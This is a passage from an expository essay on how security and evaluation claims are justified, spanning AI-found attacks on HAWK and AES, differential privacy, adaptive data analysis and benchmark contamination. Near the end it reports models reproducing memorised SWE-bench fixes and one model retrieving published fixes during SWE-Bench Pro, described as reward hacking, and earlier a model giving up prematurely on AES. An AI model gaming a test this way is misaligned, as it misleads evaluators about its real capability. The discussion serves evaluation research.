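Systems other than hash functions rely on the same sort of claim. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and submitted to NIST as a candidate standard. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in a lattice efficiently would permit an attack, but they left open whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Their result served the same purpose as Rogaway's recipe, with the symmetry in place of the collision.

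HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a usable symmetry. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage fees. The researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice such as how to keep track of ideas.

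The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no product used HAWK. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of the scheme's appeal.

The result was also easy to confirm. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) pointed out that anyone can run the code and see that it recovers keys. A claim that nobody can break a scheme can't be tested this way and can only gain support from failed searches for an attack.

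HAWK makes it harder to claim that nobody has an attack. Under the stronger version of Rogaway's theorem, a person may have the means of attack without understanding them, as with a sealed device. Before anyone thought to ask for HAWK's symmetry, anyone with access to Mythos Preview arguably had the means to find it. They would have needed $100,000 and some luck, but no expertise in lattices. Even if no person knew an attack at that time, which could have been true, it was already doubtful that nobody had the means to find one.

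A model's failure to find an attack can also be misleading. In the same project, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against AES. In early runs the model gave up, reporting that the cipher was too hard and, in one case, that "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it that models tended to give up on this problem because they thought it impossible, and kept pressing it for new ideas. It eventually found an attack on AES weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is impractical because it needs the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs. But an evaluator who had stopped after the early runs could truthfully have reported that a leading model tried to improve the attacks on AES and failed.

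### Weaknesses that two companies are keeping secret

The attack on HAWK became public with working code. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed less when they announced attacks on some widely used cryptography in a joint statement on December 5, 2026. Each company, working on its own, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, during tests of models it had not yet released. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies didn't name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so people outside the companies and the government know that the attacks exist but not what they are.

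According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's newer quantum-resistant standards. The companies reported them promptly to the American government and plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal agencies had said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that these were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

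A writer who said in autumn 2026 that nobody knew of a weakness in these systems may therefore have been wrong, with no way of finding out. Outsiders still can't tell when the claim became false, because the discovery dates are secret. The writer could safely have said only that nobody had published a weakness, which is a much weaker basis for trust.

Keeping the methods secret gives people time to change their systems, but it doesn't stop others from finding the same weaknesses. Two companies had already found them separately. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the joint statement. She warned against assuming that a few laboratories could contain mathematical discoveries, and argued that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand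 rigorous scrutiny, not from the absence of attacks.

Trust in the newer standards also depends on which attacks are known at the time. On November 30, a group of cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), about a separate set of results that Anthropic had published. One was a quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind several of those standards. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest recommended key sizes, so it is no practical threat, but the group thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards but called it urgent for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

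CIRG also asked AI laboratories to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had devoted to each. With this information, an evaluator could replace "nobody knows an attack" with a claim that readers can weigh, such as "by December 2026, these teams had put this much effort into searching with these models and had found nothing better than the published attacks". The claim would still depend on the teams reporting what they found, and it would need updating whenever a stronger model appeared.

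## Promising that two cases look alike: indistinguishability and privacy

An attacker who finds a collision can show it to anyone. Many other promises in cryptography are about what an observer can tell, and they can fail without leaving such evidence. A stream cipher, for example, stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits and combines that string with a message to hide it. The message is safe only if nobody can tell the string from a series of coin tosses. Cryptographers call a function that stretches keys this way a pseudorandom generator and often call the key a seed.

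A distinguisher is a program that receives a string from one of two sources and answers 0 or 1. Its advantage is how much more likely it is to answer 1 for one source than for the other. If it answers 1 for 53% of a generator's strings and 50% of random ones, its advantage is 0.03. When a fair coin flip determines the source, someone using this distinguisher can guess the source correctly 51.5% of the time.

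### Safe for long enough keys

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. As with traders, a distinguisher is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. Stanford's *Asymptotic Complexity* defines a quantity as negligible if, for every number c, it eventually stays below 1/nᶜ. The key length at which this starts to hold can depend on both the distinguisher and c.

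For example, a distinguisher that tries n¹⁰ of the possible n-bit keys has an advantage of about n¹⁰/2ⁿ, which is 2⁻⁵⁸ for 128-bit keys and 2⁻¹⁷⁶ for 256-bit keys. This advantage is negligible because 2ⁿ grows faster than every power of n.

This is a pointwise guarantee, with key length in place of time, because the safe key length may depend on the distinguisher. No single key length is safe against all distinguishers. Consider a program that, for keys of at most 128 bits, tries every key and answers 1 if one of them produces the input string and 0 otherwise. For longer keys, it always answers 0. It may need around 2¹²⁸ steps, but that number doesn't grow with key length, so the program counts as efficient. If the generator turns 128-bit keys into 256-bit strings, the program always answers 1 on a generated string but does so on a random string with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so its advantage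 is almost 1. For longer keys its advantage is 0, which satisfies the definition. Similar programs exist for any other cutoff, such as 256 bits or a million bits.

A distinguisher with the answers hard-coded needs little time. A table of every string that a 40-bit key can produce takes up 11 terabytes at 10 bytes per string, and looking up one string takes a moment. With enough advice, a distinguisher can defeat any fixed key length this way, though the full table for 128-bit keys would take up about 10⁴⁰ bytes. According to *The Function-Inversion Problem*, Hellman's smaller tables are still the best known precomputation attack on AES-128.

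### One rate for every distinguisher

Mihir Bellare showed in *A Note on Negligible Functions* (2002) that if the distinguishers can be put in a list, a single negligible function eventually bounds each one's advantage. This guarantee is therefore closer to a uniform one than it looks, since the definition seems to let each advantage shrink at its own rate.

Suppose the list is D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, and each has a negligible advantage. For each k, we choose nₖ, larger than nₖ₋₁, so that the first k distinguishers all have advantages below 1/nᵏ at every key length n ≥ nₖ. We then define a rate δ that equals 1/nᵏ for key lengths n from nₖ up to nₖ₊₁. This rate is negligible because k keeps rising. From key length nₖ onwards, the advantage of Dₖ is below δ.

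There are only countably many programs, so the theorem covers every efficient distinguisher without advice. Distinguishers with advice are too numerous to list, since each can have a different advice string for every key length, but a small change to the argument covers them too. For each whole number c, we take the best distinguisher at each key length n among those that use at most nᶜ steps and nᶜ bits of advice. This gives a list with one entry for each c, and every efficient distinguisher does no better than some entry on the list once the keys are long enough.

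Bellare's theorem lets cryptographers speak of a single security level for a generator instead of a separate level for each attack. In symbols, the guarantee is now ∃δ ∀D ∃m ∀n ≥ m, advantage of D at key length n ≤ δ(n). The same rate δ applies to every distinguisher D, but the key length m from which the bound holds can still depend on D.

The starting points have no upper limit, because for any k, a program that searches all keys of up to k bits has an advantage of almost 1 at key length k, and its advantage falls below δ only for longer keys. Knowing that δ exists therefore doesn't help anyone choose between 128-bit and 256-bit keys. To make that choice, an evaluator needs a bound at a stated key length, with stated limits on time and advice.

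### What 129 memorised bits can do

A generator with N equally likely seeds can be modelled as a table of N random entries. An attacker without advice who looks up T entries has an advantage of about T/N, because the generator's output looks random unless one of those entries belongs to the seed in use. For N = 2¹²⁸ and T = 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion lookups), the advantage is about 2⁻⁸⁸.

An attacker with about log₂ N bits of memorised advice can do much better without looking up anything. Dodis and colleagues state that such an attacker can always reach an advantage of about 1/√N. For 128-bit seeds this is 2⁻⁶⁴, about 17 million times the advantage from a trillion lookups.

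The reason is that a test almost never splits N strings evenly. If we toss a coin N times, the number of heads usually misses N/2 by around √N/2. Similarly, a yes-or-no test that accepts half of all possible strings will usually accept slightly more or less than half of the generator's N strings, and the difference, as a share of N, is around 1/√N. The attacker only has to know one such test and whether it accepts more or less than half of the generator's strings.

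Every generator has such a test. Suppose a generator turns n-bit seeds into strings of n + 1 bits, so there are N seeds and 2N possible strings. A parity test picks some positions in the string and checks whether the number of ones there is even. If the string comes from fair coin tosses, the number is even exactly half the time. The test's lean is the chance of an even number minus the chance of an odd number when the string comes from the generator.

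The squared leans of all 2N parity tests add up to 2N times the chance that two random seeds produce the same string, by a standard identity of Fourier analysis. That chance is at least 1/N, because the two seeds are equal with probability 1/N, so the sum is at least 2. The empty test, which picks no positions, always gives "even" and contributes 1. The fewer than 2N remaining tests have squared leans that add up to at least 1, so at least one has a lean above 1/√(2N). Its advantage is half its lean, or at least 2⁻⁶⁵·⁵ for 128-bit seeds. The advice is the list of positions that test picks, encoded as one bit for each of the 129 places in the string. If a generator's strings are longer, the attacker can ignore everything after the 129th bit.

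Bernstein and Lange described an even simpler attack on AES. It obtains the encryptions of 0 and 1, hashes them together with MD5, and outputs the first bit of the hash. They estimated that its advantage is at least 2⁻⁶⁵ with probability above 30%, and at least 2⁻⁸⁰ almost certainly. Anyone can run this test, but nobody knows the direction of its bias. Measuring a bias of 2⁻⁶⁵ would take around 2¹³⁰ samples, which is more work than trying every AES key.

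Even an attacker who knew the direction would gain little, because telling the two sources apart reliably with an advantage of 2⁻⁶⁴ takes about 2¹²⁸ strings from different seeds. But the attack undermines proofs that rely on the smaller figure. A security proof for a system with many keys often adds up one advantage for each key. With 2⁴⁰ keys, an advantage of 2⁻⁸⁸ adds up to 2⁻⁴⁸, whereas 2⁻⁶⁴ adds up to 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Bernstein and Lange recount that Koblitz and Menezes used the existence of an attack with advantage 2⁻⁶⁴ to refute the assumption behind a published security claim for NMAC, a method of authenticating messages.

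The advantage grows slowly with more advice. De, Trevisan and Tulsiani, in *Time space tradeoffs for attacks against one-way functions and PRGs*, divided the possible strings into blocks and stored a good parity test for each. An advantage of ε then takes about ε²N bits of advice, so doubling the advantage takes four times as much advice. For AES-128, they calculated that two encryptions and a prepared table of 2⁴⁹ entries give an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰, whereas 2⁶⁰ guesses at the key give only 2⁻⁶⁸. An advantage of 1% would take about 2¹¹⁵ bits, so this method is not a practical threat to encrypted messages.

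An evaluator can only promise a limit that covers attacks nobody has thought of. Dodis and colleagues proved that S bits of advice and T lookups give an advantage of at most about √(ST/N) + T/N. The best attack they knew of reaches about √(S/N) + T/N. With S = T = 2⁴⁰ and 128-bit seeds, that attack achieves about 2⁻⁴⁴, but the evaluator can safely quote only the proven limit of about 2⁻²⁴.

A salt closes most of this gap. If there are K possible salts, the proved limit becomes √(ST/KN) + T/N. With a salt as long as the seed, the limit in this example is about 2⁻⁸⁷, close to the figure for attackers without advice. The proof again assumes a random table and a draw made after the advice is fixed.

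### Forecasts that pass a chosen set of tests

Forecasts can come with the same kind of promise. Suppose a program gives each cancer patient a probability of surviving for five years. Each patient either survives or doesn't, so nobody can check a 70% forecast for a single patient. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposed checking whether outcomes generated from the program's probabilities look like the real ones.

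A distinguisher receives a randomly chosen patient's file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of tossing a coin weighted by the program's prediction. The program passes if every distinguisher in a chosen class has an advantage of at most ε in telling real outcomes from simulated ones. In stricter versions, the distinguisher may also see the prediction for that patient, get the program's predictions for other patients, or read its code.

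One distinguisher might answer 1 if the patient is a woman over 60 who survived. Its advantage is the share of patients who are women over 60, multiplied by the difference between the program's average prediction for them and their true survival rate. If they are 10% of patients and the program is wrong by 20 percentage points, the advantage is 0.02. With ε = 0.05, the program would pass this test. It would also pass the same kind of test for any group that makes up less than 5% of patients, however wrong its predictions for that group were. An evaluator who cares about small groups therefore needs a much smaller ε.

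Dwork and colleagues build a passing program by repeatedly correcting its predictions. They start with any predictions, such as 0.5 for everyone, and look for a distinguisher in the class with an advantage above ε. If there is one, they use its answers to decide which patients' predictions to raise or lower. Let h be the distinguisher's answer for "survived" minus its answer for "died", p the prediction, and p\* the true probability. The advantage is the absolute value of the average of h × (p\* − p) over patients. If that average is positive, they add εh to each prediction, and if it is negative, they subtract εh. The average squared error then changes by at most −2ε² + ε², so it falls by at least ε².

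The squared error starts at no more than 1/4 and can't go below 0, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 for ε = 0.05. The finished program contains one distinguisher for each correction, so its size is at most about 100 times that of the largest distinguisher in the class, however complicated the true causes of survival are.

The program grows far larger if distinguishers may query it about other patients. Each correction then has to include a copy of the previous program for every query the distinguisher makes, so with ten queries the size can grow tenfold at each correction. Dwork and colleagues showed that rapid growth is sometimes unavoidable, if a well-studied problem about counting groups of connected points in a network is as hard as it seems. They take this as an argument for letting auditors query the risk-scoring programs that courts use, because this allows much stronger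 tests than seeing only past predictions.

The guarantee is uniform within the class, because one program passes every test with the same ε. But the evaluator has to choose the class first. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) refers to a "predetermined class of distinguishers".

A distinguisher outside the class can defeat the program if it has memorised the outcomes. Suppose there are a million patients, half of whom will survive, and no efficient test can tell from the files which half. A program that predicts 0.5 for everyone then passes every efficient test. But a distinguisher with all million outcomes hard-coded, one bit per patient, can answer 1 whenever the outcome it receives matches its list. Real outcomes always match, while outcomes drawn from the program's predictions match half the time, so the distinguisher's advantage is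 0.5.

If a shorter list covers a share f of the patients and the distinguisher answers 0 for everyone else, the advantage is only f/2. With ε = 0.05, the program withstands anyone whose list covers at most 100,000 patients. The evaluator could also put the distinguisher with the full list into the class, but the corrections would then copy much of the list into the program. If the class contained every possible list, the predictions would have to be close to the truth for most patients.

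A new source of data can have the same effect as a list. DNA predicts little about whether someone will repay a loan, so a forecast based on DNA alone might pass every test that uses only DNA. A lender who also has the borrower's bank statements could easily tell that the forecasts are poor. Dwork and colleagues propose adding such data to the files and resuming the corrections. They also stress that a program can pass all its tests without being close to the truth, so passing shows only that the chosen class of tests can't detect the program's errors.

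### Two inches shorter than average

An organisation that publishes statistics can't choose what its readers already know. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. This promise applies to every reader, whatever else they have memorised.

Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can keep this promise. Suppose people regard their exact height as private, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. A reader knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little about her height on its own, but with the database the reader can work out her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

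The general proof constructs a fact like this for any secret. Suppose the secret is the four bits 1011, and the database answers four yes-or-no questions whose answers, 0110, outsiders can't predict. We write 1 where the two strings differ and 0 where they agree, which gives the fact 1101. People who know only this fact learn nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits some set of answers. Once they read the published answers, they can reverse the comparison and recover 1011.

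Real answers are rarely as unpredictable as coin tosses, so the proof first extracts a shorter, nearly random string from them. It also uses a kind of error correction that lets the reader recover this string from noisy answers. The promise therefore still fails when noise is added, as long as the answers remain accurate enough to be useful.

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) describes the adversary who holds such a fact as "arguably contrived". Whoever constructs the fact has to know both the secret and roughly what the database will publish. But a limit on computing time would not exclude this adversary. If the secret is easy to find in the raw data, constructing the fact takes little computation, and using it takes even less.

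Encryption can provide a guarantee much like the one Dalenius wanted, at least against adversaries with limited computing time. Only the intended reader has the key, so a message can be useful to them and still be meaningless to an eavesdropper. A public database has no such key. The person who uses its statistics may also be the one who misuses them, and needs the same information for both.

### Limiting what one record can change

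Dwork's alternative compares the database with your record in it to the same database without your record. A method of publishing results has ε-differential privacy if, for every two databases that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible results,

probability of a result in S with the first database ≤ e^ε × probability with the second.

The two databases can change places, so the limit works in both directions. For ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing your record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the published results before deciding whether to cover you, and would refuse you with probability 20% if your record were absent. With your record present, the probability of refusal would be between 18.1% and 22.1%.

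To publish a count in this way, the operator can add random noise. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1. For ε = 0.1, the noise x has a probability density proportional to e^(−|x|/10), so its magnitude averages 10 and exceeds 30 about 5% of the time. If the published number is 1,010, its density is proportional to e⁻¹ when the true count is 1,000 and e⁻⁰·⁹ when it is 1,001. The ratio is e⁰·¹, and no other published number gives a larger one. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of a million, but it makes a count of 20 nearly useless.

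The guarantee is uniform and holds for every observer, with no limit on time or advice. Whatever an observer has memorised, any yes-or-no test they apply to the published result amounts to checking whether it belongs to some set of results, and the definition covers every such set, including one that only a program with the rest of the database hard-coded could recognise. If a fair coin decides whether your record is included, an observer who knows every other record can guess the outcome correctly at most 52.5% of the time. In the terms used for ciphers, every distinguisher has an advantage of at most 0.05.

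As in the exam with the late draw, this promise depends on unpredictable noise. An observer who knows the noise can subtract it and recover the exact count. If the operator produces the noise with a pseudorandom generator, the proof that covers all observers no longer applies, and the promise also depends on how well the generator withstands distinguishers with advice.

The promise leaves Terry Gross's height unprotected. Suppose the average is taken over 10,000 Lithuanian women, whose heights are recorded between 100 and 220 centimetres. One record can move the average by at most about 0.012 centimetres, so noise of around 0.12 centimetres is enough for ε = 0.1. A reader who knows the two-inch difference still learns Gross's height to within a few millimetres. Gross was never in the database, so withholding her record could not have prevented this. Dwork says that "a bad disclosure can still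 occur", but the person's own record will not be what makes it likely.

Differential privacy avoids the impossibility result because it limits the effect of one record, which the operator can calculate from the publishing method alone. Dalenius's goal was to limit everything a reader can learn about a person, and that depends on facts the operator has never seen.

If c people add their records together, the limit weakens to a factor of e^(cε). With ε = 0.1, that is 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for a hundred, so a large family or a small village gets much less protection than one person. This weakening is unavoidable if the statistics are to be useful. We can change any database of a million people into any other by replacing its records one at a time. If ε were as small as 2⁻⁶⁴, a level that worries cryptographers, all these databases would produce almost the same results, and nobody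 could learn anything from the results.

Repeated publication weakens the protection in the same way. A hundred separate counts, each with ε = 0.1, can have a combined ε of 10. To keep the total at 0.1, the operator would have to add noise of around 1,000 to each count. Much less noise is needed if the counts form a table in which each person appears in only one cell. Adding or removing a person then changes one cell by 1, so noise of around 10 in each cell protects the whole table. Dwork proved that these limits also hold when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, provided the noise allows for the most that one record could change the answers across the whole series. This property later made differential privacy useful for protecting reused test sets.

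## Keeping a test set informative when its answers may be known

Anyone who can take a test repeatedly may learn its answers from the scores. Suppose the organiser of a competition holds 10,000 secret examples, each labelled 0 or 1. Contestants submit programs that predict the labels, see their scores and submit again. Researchers call someone who queries a data set this way an analyst. If the analyst chooses 1,000 programs before seeing any scores, the bank's bound for finite classes guarantees with 95% probability that every score is within 2.3 percentage points of that program's accuracy on new examples. The bound no longer applies if the analyst uses earlier scores to choose later programs.

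Suppose, for example, that the labels are coin tosses, so no program can expect to be right about new examples more than half the time. The analyst submits 1,000 programs, each of which gives every example an arbitrary fixed label. By chance, each score typically differs from 50% by about half a percentage point. The analyst reverses the predictions of every program that scored below 50%, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each program is now right slightly more than half the time on the secret examples, and the vote adds up these small advantages to give a score of about 60%. With 10,000 submissions, the combined program would score about 79%, but its accuracy on new examples would still be 50%.

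*Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (Elder, 2017) describes a similar attack by Blum and Hardt and points out that public leaderboards in machine learning competitions are often inaccurate for this reason.

This analyst starts with no hard fact and extracts one from the organiser. The organiser could use new examples for every submission, but the number of submissions can then grow only in proportion to the number of examples. Adding noise to the scores works better, because the attack relies on half-point differences that a few points of noise mostly hide. Dwork and five colleagues used this idea, with tools from differential privacy, to answer about n² adaptive questions accurately from n examples.

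### Why the limit is about n² questions

A statistical question asks what share of a population has some property, such as the share of examples that a program labels correctly. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number of questions that n examples can answer grows exponentially with n. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that if the analyst instead chooses questions based on earlier answers, no efficient method can stay accurate on many more than n³ of them, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and almost all cryptography depends on them. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², which methods that add noise to the answers can reach.

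In the attack, the analyst also designs the population. It writes 2,000n numbered records and puts a different secret key in each. The evaluator's method receives n records drawn at random. Each question assigns every record a value of 0 or 1 and asks for the average over all 2,000n records. The analyst encrypts each record's value with that record's key, so the method can read only the values of the records it holds. Without the encryption, the method could read every value and calculate the average exactly.

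To answer accurately, the method has to use the values of the records in its sample, so its answers gradually reveal which records those are. The analyst keeps a tally for each record, which rises when an answer leans towards that record's value and falls when it leans away. In a sample of n records, each one pulls every answer towards its own value by around 1/n, so after k questions its tally has risen by around k/n. The tallies of records outside the sample drift at random by around √k, which is smaller than k/n once k exceeds n². With n = 100 and k = 160,000, a sampled record's tally rises by about 1,600, while the others drift by about 400.

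The technique comes from fingerprinting codes, which a film distributor can use to trace pirates. Every customer's copy has its own pattern of marks, so even if several customers blend their copies, the distributor can identify one of them from the result. Hardt and Ullman used such a code to find one sampled record with about n² questions, then repeated the process for each remaining record, which took about n³ questions in all. Steinke and Ullman used an interactive code, which is like tracing pirates during a television series and cancelling each one's subscription once they are identified. This finds nearly the whole sample with about n² questions.

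Once the analyst knows the sample, it asks for the average of a value that is 0 for every sampled record and 1 for all the others. The true average is at least 0.9995, but the method has only zeros to work from. It would have the same zeros if the value were 0 for every record, so it can't be accurate in both cases.

The limit applies only if there are far more possible records than the sample could cover. If records are about n² bits long, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds without any cryptographic assumption, even for methods with unlimited computing time.

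### An analyst with nothing to learn

Elder objected that this analyst is unrealistic because it wrote the records and holds every key, so it knows the true answer to each question before asking. A contestant who knew that much about the population would have no reason to enter a competition.

Elder proposed a version in which the analyst and the evaluator start with the same public beliefs about the population. Elder found a problem there on which a large family of methods, including counterparts of all earlier proposals, fails after about n⁴ questions. Other methods might last longer, and Elder suggested that adaptive analysis may be easier in practice than the n² limit implies.

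Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, responded to the objection by splitting the adversary into two parties, which together they call a balanced adversary. A sampler chooses the population and gives the evaluator's method its sample. A separate analyst asks the questions, and the sampler tells it nothing. Nissim and colleagues proved that the limit of about n² questions still holds for efficient methods, but under the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible.

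The older attack used the same key to encrypt and decrypt each value, so the analyst had to hold all the keys. Nissim and colleagues used identity-based encryption, in which anyone with one public master key can encrypt a message to any numbered recipient, and only that recipient's secret key can decrypt it. The sampler puts the master key in every record, along with that record's own secret key. The analyst first asks for the master key one bit at a time, which the method can answer correctly because all its records contain the same master key. The analyst then encrypts each record's value to that record's number and continues as in the older attack, without learning any secret key.

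Attacks built like the known ones need public-key cryptography, because any such attack by an efficient balanced adversary would let two people agree on a secret over an open line. Suppose Alice plays the sampler and answers each question with her sample's average, while Bob plays the analyst. Eve hears every question and answer. Alice and Bob can both work out the true answer to the last question, Alice by drawing many more records and Bob because he designed the question. If Eve could work it out too, the evaluator's method could copy her calculation and survive the attack, so if the attack works, Alice and Bob share a number that Eve doesn't know.

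An eavesdropper with unlimited computing time can break any such exchange, so no balanced attack of this kind defeats every method that has unlimited computing time. Nobody knows whether such a method could answer far more than n² questions.

An earlier attempt to balance the attack with public-key encryption had not persuaded Elder, who wrote that it "just hides the same information-asymmetric attack behind a computational barrier". That is a fair description, since enough computing would recover every secret key from the master key. But evaluators have limited computing time, so the barrier is real for them. The populations in these proofs are still very strange. The limit rules out a method that works for every population, but it doesn't show that ordinary data will cause trouble after n² questions.

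### How much the answers give away

Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, showed that a population allows far more questions when the evaluator can draw records from a known source and no record is more than a fixed number of times as likely in the real population as in that source. For example, the items might come from a known process and have unknown yes-or-no labels. The encrypted attack violates these conditions because records with the right keys are a vanishing share of all possible records.

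Huh's method answers from a running summary of the data and corrects the summary only when it disagrees too much with the sample. The number of corrections has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of questions. A short list of the corrections is enough to reproduce everything the analyst saw, so relatively few different conversations are possible. A counting argument like the bank's then covers all of them at once, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

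*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the evaluator doesn't need random noise if the analyst's computing time is limited, because a pseudorandom generator seeded with a few bits from the sample can supply the noise. If the analyst's computing time is unlimited, every method without randomness fails after roughly n questions. The analyst simulates the method on every possible sample and finds a question for which any accurate answer rules out a constant share of them. About n log n such questions are enough to identify the sample.

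Steinke and Ullman built one analyst that defeats every efficient method, whereas Cohen and colleagues built a different analyst for each method and explain why they had to. A method that uses randomness amounts to a random choice among methods that don't, so a single analyst that defeated every non-random method within about n questions would defeat the random ones too. No such analyst can exist, because methods that add noise are known to last for about n² questions.

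Researchers are still working out exactly how many examples a given accuracy requires. According to *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), answering k adaptive questions with error α requires at least about √k/α + 1/α² examples when records are long, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 questions and an error of 0.05, that is about 2,400 examples.

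### A thousand bits of answers

Elder's objection has less force for tests of AI models. A company learns nothing from testing a model that has already been exposed to the answers, but it can still advertise the score. The model may also have been exposed to them accidentally, through the web.

The answers take up very little room. The answer key for a test of 500 questions with four options each is 1,000 bits, two per answer. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a language model can store by training models on random strings, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only from memory. The amount stored rose with the amount of training data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and current models have billions of them.

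At that rate, the answer key fits in 278 parameters. If the questions can come in any order, the model also has to recognise them. A 64-bit fingerprint for each question brings the total to 33,000 bits, or about 9,200 parameters. A model with a billion parameters would have room for over 100,000 such tests.

Other measurements give lower rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter from synthetic facts, and the experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8. Even at 0.8, the key and its fingerprints need only about 41,000 parameters. Capping the size of the lists restored the uniform guarantee in the daily exam, but it can't here, because any model too small to hold the answers would be too small to be worth testing.

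A model may have room for the answers without having stored them. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that text, so it can't memorise most of its training data. But models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and a popular test tends to appear on many web pages.

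### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests, written for the programmers' original fix, then check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the set.

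One reason was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

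The other reason was that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For at least some tasks, each could reproduce the real fix or exact wording from the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

Faulty tests make memorised answers more valuable, since a model that remembers the real fix can supply details that nobody could deduce. The audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. By September 2026 the top model scored 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). If the tasks hadn't changed, that model failed at most 15 and so passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Some of these passes may have been good guesses about what the programmers would want, but many probably came from memory.

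In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found evidence that memory now matters less. They looked for tasks whose project was probably in a model's training data and whose fix was still in the project's code shortly before the training cutoff. Excluding these tasks cut the success rates of the top ten entries by more than 20% on medium-difficulty tasks. But the effect shrank from about 40% for entries from 2023 to about 5% for those from 2025. They attribute this to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems. The effect could also have shrunk because newer models had seen the remaining tasks in copies of the test.

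OpenAI had recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but it retracted that advice on July 8, 2026, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which had estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken as well.

A model doesn't need to remember an answer if it can look it up during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding company Cursor, Jain reported that 63% of one model's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving the published fix. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor restricted web access and hid the project's later history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the same precautions in Epoch's own runs.

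### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

Memorised answers can reverse a ranking. *CoEval* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a small model was trained to memorise 200 public science questions. The small model then scored 100% on those questions, while GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

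Memorised answers account for about 16 points of the small model's 26-point drop. The model already scored about 10 points lower on the fresh questions before the extra training, so they were probably harder for it. An evaluator who compares old and fresh scores therefore needs to test a model known to have seen neither set, to show how much of the difference is due to difficulty.

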